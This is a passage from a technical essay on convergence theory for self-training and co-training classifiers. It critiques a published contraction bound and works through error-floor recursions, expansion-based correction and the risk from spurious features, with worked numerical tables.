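The sum and the difference of the two errors show what the inequalities do allow. Take the largest errors they permit and set c_min to zero. Adding the two lines gives

next e₁ + next e₂ = e₁ + e₂

and subtracting them gives

next e₁ − next e₂ = (1−2α)(e₁ − e₂)

Exchanging labels moves error from one model to the other without reducing the total. The table starts from errors of 0.30 and 0.20 with α = 0.4, so each round multiplies the gap between the two errors by 0.2.

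| Round | Worse model | Better model | Sum | Gap | Published bound on the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.2000 | 0.50 | 0.1000 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.2600 | 0.2400 | 0.50 | 0.0200 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.2520 | 0.2480 | 0.50 | 0.0040 | 0.108 |
| 3 | 0.2504 | 0.2496 | 0.50 | 0.0008 | 0.065 |

Both errors approach 0.25, the average of the starting values, not zero. The worst-case error falls, but only because the better model gets worse. The fall also slows quickly. The worst-case error is multiplied by 0.87 in the first round, 0.97 in the second and 0.99 in the third, so a contraction factor estimated from the first round would be far too optimistic. Pan and Woodard remark that a larger accuracy gap between the models makes λ smaller. That fits their lemma but not a fixed λ = 1−α, and the gap closes as the loop runs.

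If c_min is positive, the average of the two errors can rise by c_min every round. With c_min = 0.002, the worst-case error in this example falls to 0.256 in round 2, then rises back to 0.30 after 25 rounds. These are upper limits, and a real loop may do better, but the inequalities do not guarantee it.

When α is above one half, 1−2α is negative, and the two models swap which has the higher error rate every round. Such values are realistic, since Pan and Woodard set the weight of the pseudo-labelled data to its share of the training set in another of their proofs. With 100 true labels and 4,000 pseudo-labels, that share is 0.976. The two models would then almost exchange error rates each round, whereas the published λ would be 0.024, which implies almost instant convergence.

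Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, had already explained why co-training stops improving, without using a mixing formula. They analyse a loop in which each model labels randomly chosen examples for the other, and prove that the models' error rates and their disagreement both settle after some number of rounds. They argue that the models grow more alike because each trains on the other's labels. Eventually the loop is little more than self-training, and continuing it may make both models worse, as earlier experiments on language tasks had found.

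However, two models with equal error rates can make different mistakes. If each is wrong on 25 per cent of inputs, they may disagree on anywhere from none to half of all inputs. The mixing formula contains only the error rates, so it leaves out whether the peer is right where the student is wrong. Wang and Zhou's bound includes this by estimating a peer's contribution as the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the retrained student, minus the peer's own error rate. The bound guarantees that both models improve in the first round only if their initial disagreement exceeds the larger of e₁ + e₂/2 and e₂ + e₁/2. With errors of 0.30 and 0.20, disagreement can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50, and it must exceed 0.40. If mistakes were equally common in both classes, conditionally independent views would give a disagreement of 0.38, slightly too low for the guarantee.

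### The gap in the lemma

The lemma has a separate problem. In its proof, Pan and Woodard treat the student's training data as a mixture in which a share 1−α of the examples have true labels and a share α have the peer's pseudo-labels. They bound the lowest error any classifier can reach on this mixture, and add ξ for a student that trains on a finite sample of it. This bounds the error against the mixture's labels, but the lemma presents it as a bound on the error against the true labels.

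A student's error against the peer's pseudo-labels can be far from its true error. If the peer is wrong on 20 per cent of the advertisements, a student that classifies every advertisement correctly has an error of 20 per cent against the pseudo-labels, while a student that copies the peer, mistakes included, has none. *From Ambiguity to Action* (2026) generalises this limit to examples that can have several labels at once. The loss measured on pseudo-labels can differ from the true loss by up to the average pseudo-label error, multiplied by a constant that depends on the loss function.

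*TrustNet* (2020) reports the same difference in experiments on image classifiers. As the share of wrong training labels increased, accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell almost in a straight line. Accuracy on test images with the same kind of wrong labels fell at first, then began to rise when 60 per cent of the labels were wrong in one noise pattern and 80 per cent in another. Beyond those levels, some classes had more examples with a particular wrong label than with the right one, so a classifier scored well by reproducing the mistake.

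A standard result includes the term that the lemma leaves out. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) covers training on a mixture of data from the domain of interest and data from another domain. It proves that a classifier's error on the mixture differs from its error in the domain of interest by at most the other domain's weight times the sum of two quantities: a measure of how differently the inputs are distributed in the two domains, and the combined error, over both domains, of the best single classifier.

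In co-training, the "other domain" is the pseudo-labelled data, with weight α. The proof draws its inputs from the same distribution as the rest, so the first quantity is zero. If the student can represent the correct classifier, the second is e₂. The correct classifier makes no mistakes on the true labels and departs from the pseudo-labels on a share e₂ of the inputs, and no other classifier has a lower total. Adding αe₂ to the lemma's bound gives

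(1−α)e₁ + 2αe₂ + ξ

With a student error of 0.30, a peer error of 0.20 and α = 0.4, the bound is 0.34 plus the sampling error, which is higher than the student's starting error. In this form the bound guarantees an improvement only if the peer's error is less than half the student's. It counts wrong pseudo-labels twice, as does the theorem of Kumar and colleagues on shifting data. In a real loop the first quantity matters too, because the models accept only confident predictions and the accepted advertisements are not typical of the rest.

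The lemma's bound can be tightened, but it depends heavily on true labels. If the view is sufficient, the correct classifier has an error of αe₂ on the mixture, so the term (1−α)e₁ is unnecessary. The student's true error is then at most 2αe₂ + ξ, or 0.16 plus sampling error in the same example. But 60 per cent of that mixture has true labels, and ξ vanishes only with an unlimited supply of them. An operator with 100 true labels can build a mixture of only 167 examples in those proportions. Adding 4,000 pseudo-labels raises α to 0.976 and the bound to 0.39 plus sampling error.

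The lemma also needs more data every round to guarantee improvement. The proof requires a training set large enough for ξ to be at most half of α(e₁−e₂). If ξ falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples, a fivefold drop in the gap e₁−e₂ requires 25 times as many examples. A loop that needed 1,000 examples in the first round of the table would need 25,000 in the second and 625,000 in the third. Once the fixed c_min replaces ξ, more data cannot help, and the bound shows an improvement only while c_min is less than α(e₁−e₂). Pan and Woodard nevertheless state that the weaker model improves whenever its peer is more accurate.

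The assumptions would support a better argument than the published one. If the views are sufficient and conditionally independent, and the peer is right more often than wrong in each class, the classifier that best predicts the peer's labels from the other view is the correct one. Its true error is therefore zero, but the lemma uses only its error against the pseudo-labels, e₂.

The paper's simulations plot its formulas with hypothetical constants, so they do not test the theorem. Pan and Woodard leave experiments on real data to future work. One simulation calculates the benefit of unlabelled data as the product of the unlabelled share of the data, the rate of agreement between the models, and the independence of the views. The calculated benefit is greatest when the views are fully independent and the models agree on everything. For models that are better than chance in each class, this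 can happen only if neither makes any mistakes, in which case unlabelled data could not improve them.

### Learning from a fixed peer

The factor 1−α is correct for a simpler arrangement, in which the better model stays fixed and only the worse one retrains. Leaving out c_min and subtracting e₂ from both sides of the mixing formula gives

next e₁ − e₂ = (1−α)(e₁ − e₂)

The factor multiplies the distance between the two errors, not the error itself. With α = 0.4 and a peer fixed at 0.20, a model that starts at 0.30 goes to 0.26, 0.236 and 0.222, and approaches 0.20. If every round also adds c_min, it approaches 0.20 + c_min/α. Without c_min, two models that teach each other both approach 0.25, so by the mixing formula alone it is a mistake to let the worse model teach the better one. Co-training can be worthwhile only if a student can correct some of the errors in the labels it receives, which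 the formula does not allow for.

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Recursive Meta-Distillation*, prove a contraction of this kind for language models. Each new student learns from a blend of predicted probabilities, with weight α on a fixed original teacher and 1−α on the previous student. They measure the student's distance from the original teacher by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If every student reproduces its blend exactly, each round multiplies this distance by at most 1−α. The students converge to the original teacher, including its mistakes, so if that teacher is wrong on 20 per cent of the inputs, the final student is too.

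Flouro and Chadwick also consider students that miss the blend by a small amount ε each round, and conclude that the distance settles at ε/α or below. Their calculation adds one KL divergence to another, which is not valid in general because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. A small miss can change the distance from the original teacher by an amount of order √ε, which is much larger than ε. The calculation works for total variation distance, which obeys the inequality. In either case the fixed teacher is essential because without it, as Flouro and Chadwick point out, the process becomes self-training and errors can accumulate from round to round. Ordinary co-training has no fixed teacher, because both models change.

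### A recursion that does contract

The missing ingredient is a student that is more accurate than its labels. Suppose that a student trained on pseudo-labels with an error rate e reaches an error of

re + b

The transfer rate r is the share of the teacher's error that the student reproduces, and b is the error it would make even with perfect labels. Putting this in place of the peer's error in the mixing formula gives

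next e₁ ≤ (1−α)e₁ + α(re₂ + b) + c

and the same for e₂, with the two errors exchanged. Here c is the error that each round adds from other sources. Replacing both errors on the right with the larger one now gives

next M ≤ (1 − α + αr)M + αb + c

The contraction factor is λ = 1 − α(1−r), which is below 1 whenever r is below 1 and α is above 0. The added error is αb + c, so the floor is

(αb + c) / (α(1−r))

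If α = 0.4, r = 0.5, b = 0.02 and c = 0.002, then λ = 1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, the added error is 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.01, and the floor is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. With r = 1, λ is 1 and the formula no longer gives a finite floor, which is the failure in the published proof. The published λ of 0.6 requires r = 0, meaning the student inherits none of its teacher's mistakes.

The next table compares worst-case errors for the three versions, starting from errors of 0.30 and 0.20, with α = 0.4 and c_min = c = 0.002. The second and third columns of errors track both models separately, at the largest values the inequalities allow.

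| Round | Published theorem | Original inequalities | With r = 0.5 and b = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.262 | 0.230 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.256 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.256 | 0.156 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.260 | 0.116 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.270 | 0.071 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.290 | 0.052 |

The transfer rate need not be the same in both directions. Write r₁ for the rate at which the first model inherits the second's errors, and r₂ for the reverse. Leaving out the added errors, each round multiplies the weighted sum √r₂·e₁ + √r₁·e₂ by

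1 − α + α√(r₁r₂)

The loop therefore contracts in the long run if the product r₁r₂ is below 1, even if one rate is 1 or higher. Suppose the text model inherits a quarter of the photograph model's errors, while the photograph model inherits all of the text model's. With α = 0.4, the factor is 0.8, the same as when both rates are 0.5. The worst-case error can still rise in individual rounds when one rate exceeds 1.

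### Whether a fixed transfer rate is realistic

In some cases, a student provably inherits only part of its teacher's error. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) works out the details for linear students and squared error. Such a student can represent only certain patterns, so it inherits the part of the teacher's error that lies within those patterns and filters out the rest. In the simplest case, its error has the form re + b, where re is the inherited part and b is the error it would have with perfect labels.

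The teacher's accuracy does not determine r. In one example, Li and Cai compare two sets of teachers with the same average squared error, 5, and the same overall pattern of large and small errors. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the largest errors lie within the patterns the student can represent. Unlabelled data do not determine r either. Li and Cai construct two situations that differ only in the truth, with identical inputs, teachers' predictions and students. In one, a student's squared error is 3 lower than its teacher's, and in the other it is 1 higher. Finding r therefore requires some true labels or prior knowledge about the teachers.

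This kind of filtering is also hard to use in a loop because, in the simplest case, the first student removes everything it cannot represent. A second student of the same type can represent all of its teacher's predictions, so it copies them exactly and r is 1 from then on. Sustaining a rate of 0.5 requires a new source of correction in every round. In the regression model of Wu and colleagues, fresh inputs provide one. Each round multiplies the random part of the error by 1/(1+τ), where τ > 0 measures how strongly the fit is regularised, and the new random error added each round also dies away. Only the random part shrinks this way, since the same loop gradually loses the signal. In co-training, the correction would have to come from the difference between the views.

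A contraction factor below 1 does not by itself show that such a correction exists. The recommender bound of Zhang and colleagues has a factor ρ in the same place as r, but it puts the remaining weight on the fixed starting error E₀ rather than on the model's current error. If ρ is 1 and the filter is perfect, the bound still contracts, because it multiplies the previous error by the weight w on generated data, but it converges geometrically to a floor of E₀, the error the loop started with.

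The weighted average is also an assumption. It holds exactly for a system that uses the old model on a random share 1−α of the inputs and the retrained model on the rest. A network trained on true labels and pseudo-labels together doesn't work this way. It may be more accurate than the average if the two sources of labels correct each other's mistakes, or less accurate if a few consistent wrong labels cause errors on many similar inputs.

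The nearly straight line in *TrustNet* somewhat supports treating the student's error as a linear function of the error in its labels. But those experiments added wrong labels at random, according to fixed patterns, whereas a model's own mistakes tend to fall on similar inputs. A student may ignore 200 wrong labels scattered over 4,000 advertisements, but learn the mistake if all 200 are on advertisements for accessories that contain the word "bike". The transfer rate is low in the first case and high in the second, though the teacher's error rate is the same. The transfer rate may also change from round to round as the scattered mistakes disappear and the consistent ones remain.

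## When one model's retraining removes label errors

Self-training has only one model, so unlike co-training, it can't use a second view to correct errors. Any correction must come from the structure of the data or from the way the student learns. Two well-understood mechanisms can bring the transfer rate below 1. A student that must treat similar inputs alike can override a wrong label when most nearby labels are correct, and a student that averages over many examples can cancel out much of the noise in its pseudo-labels.

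### Similar inputs with different labels

Suppose the teacher labels the advertisement "racing bike, 54 cm" correctly but mislabels "racing bike, size 54". A student that fits every pseudo-label learns the mistake. If it must also give nearly identical advertisements the same class, it cannot fit both labels, and it fits the most pseudo-labels by choosing the one that is more common among similar advertisements.

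Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that this can correct a teacher's mistakes, even when the student is a deep neural network. They use four definitions:

- A small change to an input is a data augmentation, such as a slight crop of a photograph, followed by a shift of at most some short distance. Two inputs are neighbours if small changes can turn both into the same thing.
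- The expansion factor g describes how well connected each class is. Any small set of inputs from one class, taken together with its neighbours in that class, must make up at least g times as much of the data as the set alone. "Small" means no larger, as a share of the class, than the teacher's error rate on its worst class.
- The separation μ is the share of inputs that a small change can move into another class. Well-separated classes have a μ close to zero.
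- A classifier's inconsistency is the share of inputs on which a small change can alter its prediction.

The student minimises (g+1)/(g−1) times its disagreement with the pseudo-labels plus 2g/(g−1) times its inconsistency. For any g above 3, inconsistency therefore counts between 1.5 and 2 times as much as disagreement.

The proof is mainly a counting argument. In one example, g = 6, the teacher is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, and the student is fully consistent.

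1. Suppose the student repeats the teacher's mistakes on 3 per cent of all inputs.
2. These inputs and their neighbours in the same class make up at least 6 × 3 = 18 per cent of the data. The student is consistent, so it misclassifies all of them.
3. The teacher mislabelled only 10 per cent of the data, so at least 8 per cent had correct pseudo-labels that the student contradicts.
4. The student also contradicts the teacher on the 7 per cent of inputs where it corrects a mistake, which brings the total disagreement to at least 15 per cent.
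5. A classifier that is right everywhere disagrees with the teacher on only 10 per cent. It fits the pseudo-labels better, so the student in step 1 cannot be the best one.

The two sides are equal when the student repeats the teacher's mistakes on 2 per cent of inputs, which is the teacher's error divided by g−1. By the same count, the student makes new mistakes on at most another 2 per cent, so its total error is at most 4 per cent.

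If the student is not perfectly consistent, the counting takes longer but leads to a simple lemma: a classifier's error is at most its weighted sum minus the teacher's error e. The best student's weighted sum is no larger than that of the correct classifier, which disagrees with the teacher on a share e of inputs and has an inconsistency of at most μ. Subtracting e from the correct classifier's sum gives the theorem:

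student's error ≤ 2e/(g−1) + 2gμ/(g−1)

This bound has the form re + b, where the transfer rate r = 2/(g−1) is below 1 only if g is above 3. With g = 6, r = 0.4, so for e = 0.10 and μ = 0.005 the student's error is at most 0.040 + 0.012 = 0.052.

The condition on g also limits the teacher's error. A set that makes up a third of its class can at most triple before it fills the class, so the teacher must label more than two thirds of every class correctly. If its error on the worst class is 25 per cent, g cannot exceed 4, and r is at best 2/3.

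### When neighbours can and cannot help

For round Gaussian clouds in many dimensions, Wei and colleagues calculate that g is 1.5 when the permitted shift is short. Tripling the shift raises g to 6 for sets of up to 16 per cent of a class. Stronger augmentation also raises g because it gives every input more neighbours, but augmentation that is too strong moves inputs into other classes and raises μ.

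Expansion is a property of all the inputs that could occur, not of the training set, whose examples usually lie too far apart to be neighbours. To examine it for photographs, Wei and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that generates images, and searched everything it could generate for correctly classified neighbours of misclassified images. The neighbours they found were much closer to the misclassified images than the nearest images in a training set of 100,000. This supports the idea that misclassified images often have correctly classified neighbours, but the claim that g is above 3 is stronger because it covers every small set of inputs.

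The accessory advertisements show how the assumption can fail. The first teacher classified 600 of the 1,000 accessories as bicycles. If the only neighbours of an accessory advertisement are other accessories, those 600 mistakes can expand by a factor of at most 1,000/600, or about 1.7. That is too low for the bound above, even in a relaxed version of the theorem that requires only sets of mislabelled inputs to expand. If the teacher had mislabelled only 100 accessories, the factor could have been as high as 10. Mistakes therefore become harder to correct as confirmation bias spreads through a cluster, because fewer correct labels remain to override them.

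The theorem assumes that every input has a single true class, which makes the Bayes error zero. It therefore does not apply to ambiguous inputs, such as advertisements that read only "frame for sale, good condition".

The student must also meet a demanding consistency requirement, because an input counts as inconsistent if any small change to it alters the prediction. Training that tries a few random augmentations per image can miss such a change. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a related bound that allows some small changes to alter the prediction.

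### Repeating the correction

The theorem covers one round, and Wei and colleagues do not extend it to several. If its assumptions held in every round with the same g and μ, it would give the recursion with λ = 2/(g−1) and c = 2gμ/(g−1). The error floor would then be

c/(1−λ) = 2gμ/(g−3)

At g = 6, the floor is 4μ. With μ = 0.005, the bound falls from 0.10 to 0.052, 0.033 and 0.025 over three rounds of retraining, and approaches the floor of 0.02. The floor rises steeply as g approaches 3, reaching 8μ at g = 4 and 14μ at g = 3.5.

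Applying the theorem again requires the student to meet the conditions for a teacher, which the published bound does not guarantee. The bound limits the student's overall error, but the expansion assumption depends on the error in the worst class. With ten equally common classes, an overall error of 5.2 per cent could consist entirely of mistakes on one class, which would then have an error rate of 52 per cent.

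The gap can be closed by applying the proof to one class at a time. Start with the trained student and correct its predictions on a single class, leaving the rest alone. This cannot reduce the weighted sum, because the student already minimises it, and it makes at most a share μ of inputs newly inconsistent. If the class makes up a share p of the data and the teacher's error on it is eₚ, the student's error on that class is at most

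2eₚ/(g−1) + 2gμ/((g−1)p)

The separation term is now divided by p, the share of the rarest class, so rare classes are the most at risk. Let ā be the teacher's error on its worst class. The worst-class error cannot rise if μ is at most pā(g−3)/(2g). For ten equal classes, g = 6 and ā = 0.15, this limit is 0.00375. At μ = 0.003, the next worst-class error is at most 0.132, and the theorem applies again. At μ = 0.005, it could be 0.18, which is too high for the theorem when g = 6, so the guarantee may end after one round. With two equal classes and μ still 0.005, the bound is 0.084 and the loop can continue.

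This argument holds only if the student model is flexible enough to change its predictions on one class without changing them on the others, and if training finds the best such student. Either condition may fail for a real network.

The second student need not copy the first, as it does with Li and Cai's linear students, because the penalty on inconsistency can still favour a better classifier. Applying the lemma to a teacher as its own student shows that its error is at most g/(g−1) times its inconsistency. With g = 6, a teacher that is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs must be inconsistent on at least 4.2 per cent, and an exact copy would incur the same penalty for that inconsistency.

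Pseudo-labels are not needed if every set of up to half a class expands by some factor g above 1 and no class is too rare. Under these assumptions, Wei and colleagues prove that a classifier trained only to be consistent, while predicting every class often enough, has an error of at most μ times the larger of g/(g−1) and 2. At g = 6 this bound is 2μ, half the floor of the repeated loop. The classifier finds the groups but not their names, so someone still has to say which group contains the bicycles. Training with a teacher requires a weaker expansion assumption, because only sets as small as the teacher's mistakes need to expand.

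### Averaging in two Gaussian classes

The other source of correction is easiest to see in an example where every step has an exact formula. Two equally common classes are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Their centres are at v and −v, and m is the length of v. A classifier is defined by a unit vector β and assigns an input x to the positive class if β·x is positive.

The direction of v has the lowest error, Φ(−m), which is the Bayes error. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A direction at an angle θ to v has error Φ(−a), where a = m cos θ.

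The student multiplies every input by its pseudo-label, +1 or −1, and takes the average as its new direction. It uses no true labels, and the supply of unlabelled data is unlimited. The average follows in three steps:

1. Reverse the sign of every input from the negative class, so that all inputs have the form v + z, where z is random noise. The pseudo-labels of those inputs reverse too, so each product of input and pseudo-label stays the same.
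2. The teacher is right with probability Φ(a) and wrong with probability 1−Φ(a). The vector v therefore enters the average with a weight of Φ(a) − (1−Φ(a)) = 2Φ(a)−1.
3. Noise at right angles to β does not affect the pseudo-label, so it averages to zero. Noise along β does affect it, and averages to 2φ(a), where φ is the standard normal density.

The new direction, before rescaling to length 1, is

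(2Φ(a)−1)v + 2φ(a)β

The term in v is the signal, and the term in β is the teacher's remaining contribution. As the teacher improves, a increases, so the signal grows and the teacher's contribution shrinks.

If m = 1.5 and the teacher is at 60 degrees to v, then cos θ = 0.5, a = 0.75 and the teacher's error is 22.7 per cent. The weights are 0.547 on v and 0.602 on β. The new direction has a component of 0.547 × 1.5 + 0.602 × 0.5 = 1.121 along v and a component of 0.602 × 0.866 = 0.522 at right angles to it. Retraining therefore reduces the angle to 25 degrees and the error to 8.7 per cent. Another round reduces the angle to 5 degrees and the error to 6.8 per cent, just above the Bayes error of 6.7 per cent.

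The table gives the percentage error for this teacher and three others.

| Round | Teacher at 22.7% | Teacher at 49% | Teacher at 50% | Teacher at 77.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.7 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 77.3 |
| 1 | 8.7 | 46.8 | 50.0 | 91.3 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 39.7 | 50.0 | 93.2 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 22.5 | 50.0 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 50.0 | 93.3 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 93.3 |

At exactly 50 per cent, a is zero, so there is no signal and each new student is a copy of its teacher. Above 50 per cent, the signal has the wrong sign, and the loop converges to the best boundary with the two labels reversed. Detecting the reversal takes a few true labels, because the unlabelled data look the same whichever cloud is called positive.

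An early estimate of λ can be misleading. For the teacher at 49 per cent, the first round removes only 5 per cent of the excess error, which suggests a λ of 0.95, but the fourth round removes 88 per cent. While the teacher is close to random guessing, each round multiplies cos θ by about 1 + m², here 3.25, but the error hardly falls until cos θ is fairly large. Near the best direction, each round multiplies the angle by about a sixth and the excess error by about 0.03.

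With unlimited data, the loop has no source of excess error, so it reaches the Bayes error. Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, derive the corresponding formula for limited data, where the loop can stop before reaching the best direction.

The analysis also covers classes whose centres are spread over a continuous range. Unlabelled data improve the classifier if there is a gap between the centres of the two classes. Without a gap, a student fitted by least squares stops improving unless it uses regularisation or early stopping, both of which make it rely on the directions in which the data vary most.

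### Students that minimise a loss

Most practical classifiers are trained by minimising a loss, not by averaging. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) analyses a linear classifier trained this way. Each round takes one gradient step on a fresh batch of pseudo-labelled inputs and rescales the weight vector to length 1. The updated classifier then labels the next batch. Each of the two classes is a round cloud of points that thins out away from its centre, such as a Gaussian.

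If the first teacher's error is below a certain constant, the loop provably comes within any chosen ε of the Bayes error. The number of unlabelled examples it needs is proportional to d/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input dimensions. Training the first teacher takes a number of true labels that is proportional to d and does not depend on ε, provided the clouds of data points are far enough apart.

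The key step is to show that the average gradient always has a component towards the best direction of at least a constant times sin²θ. This gives a recursion for the squared distance between the current direction and the best one, with a contraction factor of 1 minus a multiple of the step size. Smaller steps and larger batches reduce the added error. In this proof, λ is below 1 in every round, and the operator can make the floor as low as they like, though a lower floor requires more steps.

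The constants are far from practical, however. For round Gaussian clouds, the theorem's formula gives a maximum starting error of about 0.16 per cent. The Bayes error is that low only if m is at least about 2.9, so the theorem never applies at m = 1.5, although the averaging loop converges there even from a starting error of 49 per cent. The condition for training the first teacher with so few labels is stricter still, requiring the centres to be roughly 100 standard deviations from the midpoint. Frei and colleagues show how the amount of data has to grow with d and ε, but their threshold does not indicate the starting accuracy a real loop needs.

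Takahashi (2026), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, studies students that train to completion in every round, which is closer to common practice. The results cover regularised linear classifiers on Gaussian clouds, with the numbers of dimensions and examples growing in proportion. Takahashi derives them with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that lacks a full mathematical justification, and so presents them as predictions. They agree closely with simulations.

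According to these predictions, the best settings depend on how many rounds the operator can run. With few rounds, the student should train on confident, nearly hard labels and change a lot each time. With many, it should train on soft labels with weak regularisation and change only slightly each time. When regularisation is weak, the improvement from each round is proportional to the regularisation strength and the added noise is proportional to its square, so many small steps accumulate signal with very little noise. A student trained on soft labels without any regularisation would reproduce the teacher exactly, as Kumar and colleagues also found.

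For squared loss and very weak regularisation, Takahashi finds that tan²θ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. For example, with balanced classes, m = 1.33, twice as many unlabelled examples per round as dimensions, and a regularisation strength of 0.01, reducing tan²θ by 63 per cent takes about 44 rounds, and reducing θ from 60 degrees to 5 takes about 260. The formula holds only if each round has more unlabelled examples than dimensions. Under that condition, any starting classifier that is better than chance eventually reaches the best direction. With balanced classes and enough rounds, self-training came close to the performance of a classifier trained on the same amount of data with true labels.

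### Rare classes and overlapping classes

When one class is rarer than the other, the classifier needs both a good direction and an offset, which moves the boundary away from the midpoint. Each round, regularisation slightly shrinks the weights that define the direction, but it does not shrink the offset. In Takahashi's analysis, the offset can grow so large relative to the weights that the classifier assigns nearly everything to one class, even while its direction is still improving.

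Takahashi proposes two remedies. One keeps the offset that the first classifier learned from true labels. The other makes the pseudo-labels gradually harder over the rounds, which counteracts the shrinking of the weights. With both, self-training nearly matched training on true labels even when the rarer class made up only 20 per cent of the data. Keeping this offset works only if there are enough true labels to estimate it reasonably well.

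He, Yan and Tan (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Characterization of the Generalization Error for Iterative Semi-Supervised Learning*, conclude that pseudo-labelling can do harm when the classes overlap heavily. They analyse the averaging loop in two dimensions, starting with 10 labelled inputs and using 1,000 new unlabelled ones in each round. Their measure of error fell sharply in the first round and then levelled off when the overlap was moderate (m = 1.67, a Bayes error of 4.8 per cent), but it rose from round to round when the overlap was heavy (m = 0.33, a Bayes error of 36.9 per cent).

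The measure is the gap between the loss on new data with true labels and the loss on the training data with their pseudo-labels, not the share of wrong predictions. The direction follows the same formula as before and so, with unlimited data, improves from any start better than chance, even at m = 0.33. It improves slowly, with the angle shrinking by about a tenth per round once it is small.

The estimated distance between the classes becomes less accurate. The true classes overlap heavily, but the pseudo-labels divide the inputs cleanly along the boundary. The average input in each pseudo-labelled class therefore lies about 2.5 times as far from the midpoint as the true class centre does, and the model's probabilities become much too confident. For a teacher that already has the best direction, He, Yan and Tan's formula gives a gap of 0.43 with heavy overlap and 0.07 with moderate overlap,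 compared with 0.20 for the first classifier in both cases.

The proposed remedy is regularisation, which in this model divides the student's vector by a constant. This reduces the gap but leaves every prediction unchanged. In a loop with an acceptance threshold, excessive confidence can still let through labels that should have been rejected. Heavy overlap can also raise the error rate when data are limited, since sampling noise may outweigh the small improvements in direction.

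The gap followed a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 photographs. For easily distinguished classes, such as horses and ships, it fell in early rounds and then levelled off. For hard pairs, such as cats and dogs, it rose, and regularisation helped. Pseudo-labels can also be a poor substitute for true labels when there are already many true labels. In the example with moderate overlap, the first round of pseudo-labelling increased the gap once the first classifier had more than about 30 labelled inputs, because later rounds used pseudo-labelled data in place of the labelled data.

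### Misleading features and the need for a decent start

In the Gaussian examples, a teacher only slightly better than chance is enough for retraining to remove label errors. But real data often contain features that agree with the label in the labelled set and not elsewhere. For example, if most of the hand-labelled bicycle photographs came from one dealer who uses a white backdrop, the teacher may learn to recognise the backdrop, and the student trained on its pseudo-labels will then learn to do the same.

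Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, prove that self-training can remove a classifier's reliance on a misleading feature if that feature is unrelated to the class in the unlabelled data. They use a linear classifier that relabels the data after every gradient step. Its score for an input is the sum of contributions from the genuine features and the misleading one. The loss is exp(−|score|), which is highest for scores near zero.

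Since the backdrop has no connection with the class in the unlabelled data, it acts as random noise on the score. What the noise does to the loss depends on the genuine part:

- If the genuine part is far from zero, the noise raises the average loss, because the loss curve bends upwards there. Training then reduces the weight on the backdrop.
- If the genuine part is close to zero, the noise lowers the average loss by pushing scores away from the peak. Training then increases the weight on the backdrop.

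A misleading feature such as the backdrop loses its influence only if inputs with a clear genuine signal affect training more than the others do. Chen and colleagues show that low average loss at the start does not ensure this. In their counterexample, the classifier is already right and extremely confident on most inputs. The loss is almost flat there, so those inputs have almost no further influence on training. A small group of uncertain inputs then determines the outcome, and the weight on the misleading feature grows.

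The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the genuine feature to consist of well-separated clusters that are neither too wide nor too narrow. It also requires the first classifier to have a low loss and not to rely too heavily on the misleading feature. The weight on that feature then converges geometrically, falling below any chosen ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). This theorem does not bound the final error rate, but a second one does when the genuine feature is a single number with a Gaussian distribution in each class. In that case, retraining leads to the best classifier if the first classifier is accurate enough.

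Chen and colleagues tested neural networks on two kinds of image. In celebrity photographs, hair colour matched gender perfectly in the labelled set but not in the unlabelled set. They also coloured handwritten digits so that the colour usually matched the digit in the labelled set but was random in the unlabelled set. The figures are percentage accuracy on images like the unlabelled ones.

| Task | Before self-training | After |
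|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, gender | 81 | 88 |
| Digits, two groups | 94 | 96 |
| Digits, ten classes, colour matches 95% of the time | 82 | 91 |
| Digits, ten classes, colour matches 97% of the time | 72 | 67 |

In the experiment with two groups of digits, self-training corrected 349 of 10,000 test predictions and made 86 correct ones wrong, so the error fell from 6.3 to 3.7 per cent. For more than 90 per cent of the test images, the network's scores came to depend less on colour and to favour the class suggested by the digit's shape more strongly, as the theory predicts.

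In the last row of the table, retraining made a usable classifier worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the low starting accuracy, but the stronger match between colour and digit caused both that low accuracy and the network's greater reliance on colour, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The starting accuracy of 72 per cent was still far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes, so beating chance is not enough to ensure that retraining helps when a misleading feature competes with the genuine one.

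## When two models can correct each other

A photograph model that relies on one dealer's white backdrop to identify bicycles may be unable to correct itself from its own pseudo-labels. A text model can help because its input doesn't include the backdrop. If the text model's labels are mostly right, and its mistakes are unrelated to what is in the photographs, then a photograph model trained on those labels will learn that bicycles predict them much better than backdrops do. Co-training theory describes how different the two views, here photographs and text, must be for this to happen.

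### The 1998 theorem

In Blum and Mitchell's theorem, each example is a pair (x₁, x₂), here a text and a photograph. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Both views are sufficient: some classifier f₁ is always right from x₁ alone, and some classifier f₂ from x₂ alone.
- The views are conditionally independent given the true class.
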